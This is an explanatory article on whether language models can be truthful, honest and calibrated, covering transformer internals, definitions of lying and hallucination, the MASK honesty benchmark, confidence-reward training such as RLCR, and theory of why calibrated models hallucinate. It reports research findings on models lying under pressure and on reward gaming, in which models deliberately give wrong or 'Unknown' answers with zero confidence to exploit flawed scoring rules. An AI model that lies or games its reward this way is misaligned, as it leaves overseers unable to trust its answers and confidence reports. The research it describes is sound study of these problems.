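# Can neural networks be made truthful, and can truth be found inside them?

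## What do truthful, honest and calibrated mean for a neural network?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which an automatic training procedure sets using examples. Large language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, take in text and produce more text. People ask them about subjects such as medicine, law and history. Some of the answers are false, and the false ones tend to read exactly like the true ones. Researchers want models to produce only true statements and to indicate how certain each one is. What happens inside these networks is poorly understood, and it is unclear how much this hinders that goal.

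People often use "truthful", "honest" and "calibrated" almost interchangeably, which makes the question harder because a model can have one of these properties without the others. Honesty in particular depends on what happens inside the network, so it helps to understand that first.

### From text to the next token

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which can be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. In an example from *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026), a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces them with the identifiers 359, 71 and 66291. The network then looks up a vector for each identifier, which is a long list of numbers learned in training.

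Nearly all current language models use the transformer architecture, which passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each token has a vector, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. In each layer, attention first moves information between positions. For each token, it computes weights over that token and the earlier ones, then adds a weighted mix of information from their vectors. If "baseball" came earlier in the passage, this step can remove the animal associations from the vector for "bat". A small feed-forward network, usually called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), then processes each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, describes attention as mainly routing information and the MLPs as often retrieving facts.

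In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), the vector $h$ for one token changes at layer $\ell$ like this:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{MLP}}$$

After the last layer $L$, the network rescales the vector (LN, for layer normalization) and multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$ with one row for every token in the vocabulary. That yields a score per token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

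$$p(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{LN}(h_L))$$

Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. If there are only three candidate tokens, with scores of 5, 3 and 1, their probabilities are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. The program picks a token, usually with some randomness, appends it to the text and runs the calculation again. The network's activations are the numbers it computes along the way, as opposed to its parameters, which stay fixed.

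Nothing in this calculation refers to truth. After "The capital of Australia is", a model may split its probability among "Canberra", "the" and "located", even if all three continuations would lead to the right city. A true statement can therefore get a low probability because there are many ways to word the same fact. A false statement can also get a high probability if it is a popular mistake.

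### What training rewards

Pre-training produces a base model by adjusting the network's parameters to raise the probability of each next token in an enormous body of text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) treats this as density estimation, which means fitting a probability distribution to a body of text. The objective favours true sentences only indirectly. Writers mostly agree about where Paris is, so a network that encodes the fact predicts their text better. But where writers commonly repeat a misconception, the network also predicts their text better by repeating it.

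Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first train it on examples of instructions paired with good responses. They then reward outputs that human raters prefer or whose final answers pass an automatic check for correctness. Many current models also learn here to write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Post-training rewards truth more directly than pre-training does, but only as far as the rater or checker can recognise it, so an error that convinces the rater gets the same reward as a correct answer.

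### Readable numbers, opaque network

Anyone with a copy of a language model can print the exact value of every parameter and activation, whereas a brain scan, as Keller and Eisenmann point out, typically averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons at a time. But people have no key for translating the model's numbers into meanings. Developers choose the architecture and the training objective, and the training procedure finds the parameter values.

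Scale is part of what makes neural networks hard to interpret. *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers* (2026) describes a transformer small enough to interpret completely. The model has one layer, two numbers per token vector, a vocabulary of 12 tokens and a window of eight. DeepSeek-V3, from the end of 2024, has more than 600 billion parameters.

Most neurons (single units in the network, each with one activation value) don't stand for one thing, which makes a network hard to understand even by patiently examining one neuron at a time. In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 write explanations for the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2. According to Keller and Eisenmann, the explanations matched the real behaviour of somewhat more than 1,000 neurons well but failed for the vast majority. Many neurons respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human reader. A leading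 explanation is superposition, in which the network encodes more features than its vectors have dimensions by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations, nearly at right angles to the others. A single neuron's activation then depends a little on many features. Barez and colleagues class superposition as a hypothesis for large models, since neurons with several meanings can also arise without it.

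A network is opaque in the sense that nobody can say in general which of its numbers carry a given piece of information or how the network uses them, even though every number is visible. No known entry in the residual stream is labeled "the model takes this to be true", so researchers have to find out by experiment whether anything there plays that role.

### Truthful, honest, and lying

A model is truthful when what it asserts is true. It is honest when it asserts only what it internally takes to be true. Owain Evans and colleagues drew this distinction in *Truthful AI* (2021), a conceptual work on the standards that AI systems should meet, and added the word "undeluded" for a system whose beliefs are true. For any claim P:

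- Truthful: if the model asserts P, then P is true.
- Honest: if the model asserts P, then the model takes P to be true.
- Undeluded: if the model takes P to be true, then P is true.

A model that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful. Truthfulness by itself guarantees neither of the other two.

Human examples show that honesty and truth are separate properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the example of George telling Hillary that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction. If the claim is false but George sincerely believes it, he has made an honest error. A model that repeats an outdated population figure from its training text makes the same kind of error. The encyclopedia takes the opposite case from Sartre's story *The Wall*, in which Pablo Ibbieta, a prisoner in the Spanish Civil War, tells the guards that a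 comrade is hiding in the cemetery. Ibbieta is lying, because he thinks the comrade is somewhere else, but his statement happens to be true, and the guards arrest the comrade there.

A model lies when it makes a statement while internally taking it to be false, even if the statement turns out to be true. The usual philosophical definition also requires that the speaker intend the listener to believe the statement. Intentions are at least as hard to establish in a network as beliefs, so the definition without intention is more practical for experiments. *Truthful AI* uses "lie" differently, for falsehoods that something actively selects for. If training rewarded a flattering falsehood, that falsehood would count as a "lie" in this sense even if nothing inside the network registered it as false.

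Whether a model is honest also depends on what counts as an assertion. In its constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic distinguishes sincere assertions from performative ones, which both speaker and listener know do not express the speaker's own view. By this standard, a villain's speech in a story or a persuasive essay that the user asked for is not dishonest.

Checking whether a statement is truthful means comparing it with the facts, but checking whether it is honest requires knowing what the model takes to be true, which is hard to read from the network itself. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) therefore relies on the model's answers. It defines a model's belief as the answer the model gives to neutral questions, provided the answer stays consistent when asked for several times. It then tests the model on the same matter under pressure, for instance in a scenario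 where a false figure would serve the user's purposes, and counts a lie whenever the model's statement contradicts its belief. It scores accuracy separately, by comparing the belief with the ground truth.

Across 27 models available by early 2025, accuracy scores rose with the amount of computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty scores tended to fall (−0.60). This shows that a model can become better informed without becoming more honest. The negative correlation is not evidence that computation makes models dishonest, because the models came from several companies with different post-training, and Ren and colleagues attribute the differences largely to design decisions and fine-tuning.

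One weakness of this method is that it still measures belief through the model's outputs. If a model gave the same false answer under neutral questioning and under pressure, while something in its activations marked the answer as false, MASK would classify the answer as an honest mistake. Some scenarios also ask for text meant to mislead a third party, which MASK counts as lying because the intent to mislead is built into the scenario. Under Anthropic's constitution, at least some of this text would count as performative and be judged by the harm it might do.

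Sources use these terms differently, so results are easy to misread. Anthropic's constitution calls a model "truthful" if it sincerely asserts only what it believes, which is honesty as defined above. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) uses "honesty" for recognising the limits of one's knowledge and expressing calibrated confidence. A model could improve on that measure and still lie under pressure as often as before.

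### Hallucination

"Hallucination" has the least settled definition of these terms. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited 91 papers from major conferences with the word in their titles and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Others counted unfaithful summaries, faulty reasoning, or answers that openly expressed doubt as hallucinations. Of the 24 first authors who replied to a survey, 23 thought hallucination should be kept separate from uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

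The most useful definition of hallucination here is a false statement presented as fact, whatever its cause. Kalai and colleagues give a clear example. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, in day-month format and only if known, and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January on three attempts. His birthday is in autumn. Answering "I don't know" would have been an abstention, not a hallucination.

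The definition deliberately doesn't specify why a network makes a false statement. The network may lack the fact, or it may contain the fact but fail to produce it. Kim and colleagues find that some wrong answers become right when the question is reworded, while others stay wrong under every wording they tried. The network may also be lying. A single false sentence isn't enough to tell which of these is the cause.

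### Calibration, with numbers

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. About 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be right, and likewise at every other level of confidence. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, not of any single answer.

Suppose a model answers twenty questions and attaches a confidence to each. Grouping the answers by confidence gives:

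| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Hit rate | Gap | Share of answers × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 7 | 70% | 20 points | 10 points |
| 60% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 0 points | 0 points |
| 20% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 20 points | 5 points |

The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between confidence and hit rate, with each group weighted by its share of the answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{\text{groups}} \frac{\text{answers in group}}{\text{all answers}} \times |\text{hit rate} - \text{confidence}|$$

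Here it comes to 15 percentage points, or 0.15. The model is overconfident at the top of its range and underconfident at the bottom. Twenty answers are far too few to judge calibration, because even a perfectly calibrated model that gave five answers at 60% confidence would get exactly three right only about a third of the time.

If we replace the confidence on each of the same twenty answers with 60%, the ECE drops to zero, because twelve of the twenty are right. The model is now perfectly calibrated, but its confidence no longer helps a user decide which answers to double-check. Before the change, the user could at least tell that the answers at 90% were safer than the answers at 20%.

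A calibrated model can also be wrong nearly all the time. A model with no information about a person's birthday could name any date with a confidence of 1 in 365, and it would be right about that often. Kalai and colleagues point out that a base model that spreads its probability evenly over all possible strings has no calibration error by their measure, even though it contains no information about the language. Low calibration error is therefore useful only in a model that has some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Developers who train models to express confidence usually use proper scoring rules, which reward reporting one's real probability, rather than ECE.

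AUROC measures how well a detector tells positive cases from negative ones. It is the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 1 is perfect, and 0 means every positive case scores below every negative one. With right answers as the positive cases, the confidences in the table have an AUROC of about 0.63, and the uniform 60% has an AUROC of 0.5. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on positive cases and the accuracy on negative cases. A lie detector that labels everything "honest" therefore gets a balanced accuracy of 50%, even on a test where nine statements in ten are honest and its plain accuracy is 90%.

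### Two routes

Researchers try to make models more truthful in two broad ways. The first is to score what a model states and how confidently it states it, then adjust the parameters to improve the scores. This doesn't require a theory of what the activations mean, but it does require a source of correct answers. The second is to read the model's internals, typically with probes, which are small classifiers trained to detect a property from the activations. Researchers hope that the activations encode whether a claim is true even when the model's answer is false, in which case they could use the activations to expose a lie or correct an error that no rater would catch.

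## Can a network be trained to state how likely it is to be right?

Training a model to state its confidence can only work if the network computes some signal that separates its right answers from its wrong ones. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) studied models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters and found good evidence that large base models compute such a signal.

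The researchers began with multiple-choice questions, where the options carry letters and the model's confidence in an option is the probability it gives that letter. On a wide range of subjects, the largest models' probabilities closely matched how often the answers were correct. This match, called calibration, improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples. But when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, and even the largest model picked that option too rarely.

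Most real questions aren't multiple choice, so the researchers had the model write an answer, then showed it the question with that answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. They call the probability the model assigns to "true" P(True). P(True) stayed near 50% and was poorly calibrated with no examples in the prompt, but became reasonably calibrated with examples. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were then right far more often than the model's answers in general.

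They also sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained the network, with an extra output added, to predict from the question alone what share would be right. On new trivia questions this prediction, called P(IK) for "I know", was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.86. It carried over unevenly to other tasks, with an AUROC of 0.93 for arithmetic but only 0.61 for story completion and 0.62 for school maths problems. Calibration on other tasks was often poor, mostly because the model was underconfident. When the training questions also covered story completion, the AUROC for that task rose to 0.85.

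### What post-training does to calibration

Pre-training already encourages base models to give accurate probabilities, because it scores the network by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. This is a proper scoring rule, so the network does best by giving each token its real probability. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that base models' probabilities also tend to be accurate for whole answers. If about 70% of a base model's sampled answers to a question mean the same thing, that answer tends to be right about 70% of the time. This held even for models with a billion parameters or fewer.

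OpenAI found in 2023 that GPT-4's base model was well calibrated and that post-training made its calibration clearly worse. In OpenAI's test, the model answers with a single letter from A to D, and the probability it gives that letter counts as its confidence. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) repeats this test on newer models.

Kadavath and colleagues had already seen this in a model trained on human preferences, and they found a simple fix. Training on rewards shifts probability toward the outputs that earn the highest reward, which makes the top probabilities too high. Dividing all the scores by a fixed number, the temperature, before the softmax step spreads the probability out again. In the earlier example with token scores of 5, 3 and 1, a temperature of 2.5 lowers the top probability from 86.7% to 60.6%. That same temperature largely fixed the model's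 calibration on three tests, so post-training had distorted the information in the probabilities but not destroyed it.

*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) makes a similar correction without needing to know the correct answers, by using a small base model as the reference for a post-trained one. With a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model as the reference, GPT-4o's ECE fell from 21.2% to 7.0%.

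Later measurements of how much tuning harms calibration differ. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares six base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 points but also raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points, and putting the question in chat format added another 2.7 points to ECE. The chat format may matter because, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes, tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer that appears as their own output than in the same answer from a user.

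*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* compared three versions of one Mistral model. The base version and the one that had only learned from example responses were better calibrated than the one that had also learned from pairs of preferred and rejected responses, which was significantly miscalibrated. The cause may be that learning from preferences doesn't use the logarithmic score that pre-training and imitating examples share.

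However, *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that post-trained Qwen3 models had lower ECE and higher AUROC than their base models across sizes, so post-training doesn't have to hurt calibration. The effect probably depends on the training recipe and on how researchers extract the model's confidence.

### Deriving a reward for candour

Post-training that rewards correct final answers is a form of reinforcement learning. A program samples several of the model's responses to each question and makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so a model scores higher by guessing, as in an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. A guess with a 10% chance of being right gets 0.1 on average. The model's stated confidence doesn't affect the reward.

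*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) tested whether this training could still favour calibrated responses by accident. It sampled many responses per question from base models and measured the probability of the final answer in each. The probabilities clustered close to 1, so there were no calibrated responses for the reward to reinforce.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, put confidence into the reward directly. After its answer, the model states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $c = 1$ for a right answer and $c = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

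$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

The squared term is the Brier score, which dates from a 1950 paper on checking weather forecasts. A right answer earns $1-(1-q)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-q^2$. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p\,[1-(1-q)^2] - (1-p)\,q^2 \;=\; 2pq - q^2 \;=\; p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

Only the last term depends on the reported probability $q$, and it is zero when $q = p$, so the model scores best on average by reporting its real chance of being right. Its average score is then $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the model also raises its score by giving the answer most likely to be right. With $p = 0.7$, an honest report scores 0.49 on average and a claim of certainty scores 0.40.

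An answer to a factual question is either right or wrong, so the "chance" $p$ that it is right means the share of right answers among all the cases that the network can't tell apart. A network that extracts more information from the question can sort its answers into finer groups.

Other penalties that look reasonable can discourage honest confidence reports. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests subtracting the absolute difference between confidence and correctness, $|q - c|$. With $p = 0.7$, the expected penalty is 0.42 for honestly reporting 70% but only 0.30 for claiming certainty. A model trained this way does best by rounding its confidence to 0% or 100%.

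A logarithmic score passes this test but has a different problem. Suppose a right answer earns $1 + \ln q$ and a wrong one earns $\ln(1-q)$. The best report is again $p$. But at $p = 0.3$, an honest attempt earns on average

$$0.3 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.7\ln 0.7 \approx -0.31$$

A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns $\ln 1 = 0$, which is more than an honest attempt earns. With the Brier reward, the honest attempt earns 0.09 and the deliberately wrong answer still earns 0. The table gives the expected reward for an honest report under three rules, and a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0 under all of them.

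| Chance of being right | Correctness minus Brier | Correctness plus log score | Correctness minus twice Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.23 | −0.08 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.31 | −0.12 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 | 0.00 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.72 |

The problem arises when a model gives a right answer with low confidence. A model that states 1% and is right gets a log score of −4.6, which far outweighs the bonus of 1 for correctness. Damani and colleagues prove that, at every level of confidence, the bonus must be at least as large as the extra penalty for being right instead of wrong. This extra penalty has no upper limit under the log score, but under the Brier score it is $(1-q)^2 - q^2 = 1 - 2q$, where $q$ is the stated confidence, and so never exceeds 1.

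They also tried the Brier and log rewards on a toy task. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options, then had to predict the next draw or pass by giving an answer that could never be right. Its accuracy was 34.4% with the Brier reward and 0% with the log reward.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards are safe from this kind of gaming. Let a right answer with confidence $q$ earn $f(q)$ and a wrong one earn $g(q)$. A reward gives the model no reason to misreport or to answer wrongly on purpose exactly when

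$$\frac{f'(q)}{q-1} = \frac{g'(q)}{q} \le 0 \ \text{ for all } q, \qquad \text{and} \qquad f(q) \ge g(q) \ \text{ as } q \to 0$$

The slope condition ensures that no report does better than $p$. The condition at zero requires the reward for a right answer to be at least as high as the reward for a wrong one when the model has almost no confidence in the answer. The Brier reward meets both conditions, since both ratios equal −2 and both rewards start from 0. The log version and the doubled Brier penalty meet the slope condition but fail the one at zero. The plain correctness reward also meets both, but only because both ratios are 0, so the model's reported confidence doesn't affect its reward. If the ratios are strictly negative, $p$ is the only best report.

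### What happened in training

Damani and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with seven billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several supplied paragraphs. They deleted one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. Each response contains reasoning, an answer, a short analysis of what could be wrong with the answer, and a number giving the probability that the answer is right. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and six other sets of questions, from trivia to graduate-level science.

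| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other tests | ECE, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On familiar questions, calibration improved with almost no loss of accuracy. In a second run on maths problems, expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.10 with RLCR and 0.26 with the correctness reward, at nearly the same accuracy. Most of the improvement comes from the reward. Prompting the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis.

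Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, used the log score and avoided sabotage in another way. The model first writes its answer, then states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. Training treats the answer as fixed and rewards only the confidence, so the model can't improve its score by changing the answer. They also keep the corresponding probability slightly above 0 and below 1, because the logarithm could otherwise become infinite. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.023 while accuracy stayed at 63%. AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86, so the model also became much better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

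Tan and colleagues found that gaming happens outside toy tasks, though not always. They trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA questions with some paragraphs removed. The correctness reward gave 63% accuracy on the easy questions and 21% on the hard ones. The doubled Brier penalty gave 53% and 10%, and the log version gave 20% and 2%. The relative losses were largest on the hard questions, where the theory predicts that sabotage increases the reward most. With the doubled penalty and the log version, accuracy on a set of difficult maths problems fell to almost zero, and in some responses the model wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The same two rewards did almost no harm on the ordinary HotpotQA questions.

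The ordinary Brier reward kept accuracy close to that of the correctness reward throughout. But one of the rewards that satisfy all the conditions, a mixture of Brier and log scoring, reached only 33% on the easier part of the difficult maths set, against 53% for correctness alone. The proofs show which behaviour would earn the most reward, but training doesn't always produce it. In the maths tests in *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026), RLCR also scored lower than correctness-only training, by about two points with Qwen2.5-7B and about seven points with a Llama reasoning model (52.1% against 59.5%).

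### Four channels for confidence

A number in the text is only one place to look for a model's confidence. Researchers can also use the probabilities of its tokens, the agreement among repeated answers, or a readout from its activations, usually with a probe. Bani-Harouni and colleagues compared all four on TriviaQA with the same Llama model:

| Source of the confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
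| Stated number, no training | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.32 | 0.78 |
| P(True), no examples in the prompt | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| Agreement among repeated answers | 0.11 | 0.82 |
| Probe on the activations | 0.02 | 0.82 |
| Stated number after Rewarding Doubt | 0.02 | 0.86 |

Before training, the model nearly always stated a confidence of 8 or more out of 10, so these numbers were useless for deciding which answers to double-check. Yet the probe shows that the model's activations already held good information about which answers were right. Bani-Harouni and colleagues conclude that the training teaches the model to express this information. That is plausible, but after training the stated confidence was somewhat better than the probe's estimates, so the training may also have improved the model's own estimate.

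Token probabilities rank answers fairly well but are far too high. Reasoning makes this worse, because the chain of thought has usually settled on an answer before the model writes it, so the answer's tokens get probabilities near 1 even when the reasoning is poor. In Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA test, the answer's probability had a slightly higher AUROC than RLCR's stated confidence (0.72 against 0.69), but the probability's ECE was 0.36.

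Checking whether a model's responses agree requires no special training or access to the network's internals, but the model has to answer each question several times. Agreement is also misleading when the model keeps making the same mistake. Probes take little compute to run, but training them requires access to the activations and a set of answers marked right or wrong.

A probe's advantage can also vanish on new material. When Bani-Harouni and colleagues applied the TriviaQA probe to medical exam questions, its ECE was 0.21, against 0.11 for the trained model's stated confidence. On commonsense questions, the probe's ECE was 0.48, against 0.29. Damani and colleagues found that a linear probe's ECE rose from 0.10 on HotpotQA to 0.38 on the other tests. They also trained a second model to judge the first one's answers. It did better than the probe, at 0.07 and 0.24, and on familiar maths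 problems it separated right from wrong answers better than RLCR did (an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67). So stated confidence isn't always the best of the four methods, and probes beat it in some other settings, but it is the only one that a user can read directly in the answer.

### Why stated numbers are still unreliable

Several papers from 2026 find that the confidence numbers models state are cruder than a low ECE suggests. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled responses to maths problems from three reasoning models before any confidence training. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 0.5, even though many of the answers were wrong. When they then trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, ECE fell but AUROC didn't improve, and the model kept using the same few high values. Its accuracy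 was 39.1% lower on a harder maths test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

The cause lies in how reinforcement learning works. It can only reward responses that the model actually produces. For a model that chooses among a fixed list of confidence values, Wang and colleagues show that the push towards or away from value $i$ is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

where $\pi_i$ is how often the model states that value, $u_i$ is the expected reward for it, and $J$ is the average reward over all values. If the model states "30%" once in a thousand responses, "30%" gets almost no push, however well it would score.

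To address this, they train the model on examples before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and label each with a target confidence, halfway between the question's success rate and the response's result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 are right, the right ones get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3, which still average out to the success rate of 0.6. They pick an equal number of responses for each target value, so that the model is trained on the whole range. This lowered calibration error and raised AUROC with all five reinforcement learning methods they tried.

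Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, think that better rewards can't solve the problem as long as the model writes its confidence as text. In their tests, models trained with RLCR and a similar method effectively used fewer than ten different values, and right and wrong answers shared them. Their alternative reserves two tokens, one for high confidence and one for low, and takes the confidence from their relative probability:

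$$\text{confidence} = \frac{P(\text{high})}{P(\text{high}) + P(\text{low})}$$

This number can take any value between 0 and 1. The network calculates it directly, without randomly sampling text in between, so the training procedure can compute exactly how changing each parameter would affect it. The method had the best accuracy and calibration in their comparisons on maths and programming. However, it turns the model's statement back into a token probability, which a developer has to extract and display.

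Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, found another weakness in RLCR. A model trained with it can give the same answer in slightly different words with quite different confidences. They dropped the stated confidence and trained the agreement among answers instead. Their reward favours right answers that match the model's other attempts and wrong answers that differ from them. To get a confidence, they grouped sampled answers by meaning and measured how spread out the answers were across the groups. The confidence is 1 if all the answers mean the same thing and 0.5 if they split evenly between two meanings.

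Across four question sets with a Llama model, this method had an average ECE of 0.11 and an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.16 and 0.70 for RLCR and 0.20 and 0.78 for Rewarding Doubt. With a Mistral model, it roughly tied with Rewarding Doubt. So the ranking of methods isn't settled and depends partly on the model.

Some questions don't have one best answer. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends RLCR so that the model lists several candidate answers, each with its own confidence and Brier penalty. For a feverish patient who was coughing blood, one response gave tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%. On a set of medical cases, the model's lists of three contained more correct diagnoses than three separate responses from an ordinary RLCR model, but its first choice was right 43% of the time instead of 55%.

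### Unfamiliar questions, long answers and marking

Calibration gets much worse when the questions change. RLCR's ECE rose from 0.03 on HotpotQA to 0.21 on the six other tests. Lee and Lee got 0.20 to 0.28 for three models trained on maths and tested on science, trivia and other questions. Their own method, which also has the model rate its reasoning, lowered this to between 0.16 and 0.19. This is much better than the 0.45 to 0.53 of models trained only for correctness, but an average gap of around 20 points is still too large for a doctor or lawyer to rely on the stated confidence.

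The training also transfers unevenly to new kinds of questions. When Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained a model on trivia, its ECE fell from 0.45 to 0.11 on medical questions. On commonsense questions, ECE stayed at about 0.29, although AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64. Damani and colleagues found that on unfamiliar questions their model often gave high confidence to several contradictory answers, with a total above 100%. Training on more varied questions may help, as it did for P(IK) in 2022, but a developer can't include every kind of question that users will ask.

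Long answers are harder still, because a single confidence number doesn't show the user which claims are doubtful. If an answer makes ten independent claims and each has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only 35%. Bani-Harouni and colleagues took a step towards rating each claim by training a model to rate each item when a question calls for a list of answers. ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.08, but AUROC reached only 0.69, compared with 0.86 for single trivia answers. Tan and colleagues describe a related method that attaches a confidence to every sentence and scores it with a log rule, which requires judging whether each sentence is true.

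All of these rewards require a person or program to mark the answers. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* notes that correct answers are typically unavailable for open-ended text. Marking short answers is also imperfect. Bani-Harouni and colleagues count a trivia answer as right if its words overlap enough with the reference answer. Damani and colleagues restricted their maths training to problems with numerical answers because errors by the automatic checker could make training unstable.

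The model learns to predict the marker's verdict, so marking errors affect its stated confidence. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects one right answer in ten and never accepts a wrong one. A model that is right 80% of the time then maximizes its reward by stating 72%. If the markers share a misconception, the same reward trains the model to be confident in it. The method provides no training signal for questions that nobody can mark, so the model's confidence on those depends entirely on what carries over from questions that can be marked.

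## Why do trained models still state falsehoods with confidence?

Language models often compute a fairly good signal of which of their answers are right, yet the assistants built on them still invent facts. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) describe asking three popular assistants in November 2025 what "PGGB" stands for. All three gave wrong answers instead of abstaining. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

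### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a model that predicts text well must produce false statements at a certain rate, even if everything in its training text is true. In one of their examples, Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. They call facts like this arbitrary because no rule lets anyone work them out, so a network can only get them by having read them. A statement such as 572 < 120,523 is systematic, because a network can get it right by learning a rule.

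Suppose the training text consists of a million posts, each stating one fact about somebody's lunch, and 200,000 of those facts appear in exactly one post. The chance that the next post states a fact that isn't in the collection is then about 20%. This estimate goes back to Alan Turing. It works because if you remove a post at random, there is a 20% chance that its fact appears in none of the others, so it would have been new to anyone who had read only those.

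A good predictor of the next post therefore has to assign about 20% of its probability to lunches it has never encountered. It can't distinguish the ones that took place from the other plausible ones, so it spreads the 20% over all of them, and nearly all are false. When a program generates posts from these probabilities, about one in five describes a lunch that never happened. The invented posts sound as certain as the real ones because people rarely express doubt about what they ate when they post about their lunch.

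With 99% probability over possible training sets, the bound is

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; M - \text{miscalibration} - 300\,\frac{F}{H} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $M$ is the share of training facts seen exactly once, $F$ is the number of true facts, $H$ is the number of plausible false ones and $n$ is the number of documents. If there are a million false lunches for every true one, the last two terms come to 0.03 and 0.7 percentage points. A perfectly calibrated model then hallucinates at least 19.3% of the time.

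A model is "calibrated" here if it generates pieces of information about as often as they occur in real text. More precisely, all the pieces of information that it generates with probability $z$ have an average probability of $z$ in real text. This is unrelated to the confidence expressed in its answers.

The proof assumes that the documents are independent samples from a world that doesn't change, that each contains at most one fact, and that the model writes without a prompt. Most of these assumptions make the model's task easier. The proof also requires that false candidates far outnumber true ones and that no unseen candidate is much more likely than the rest. This last condition is important because if most people ate the same lunch every day, the network could learn their habits and guess well, which would weaken the bound.

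*Innovation* (2026) points out that a "fact" in this framework is anything that the source of the documents can contain. A model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates, in this sense, when it produces statements that are absent from Wikipedia. The theorem is therefore about departures from the text, which are the same as departures from the truth only if the text is accurate.

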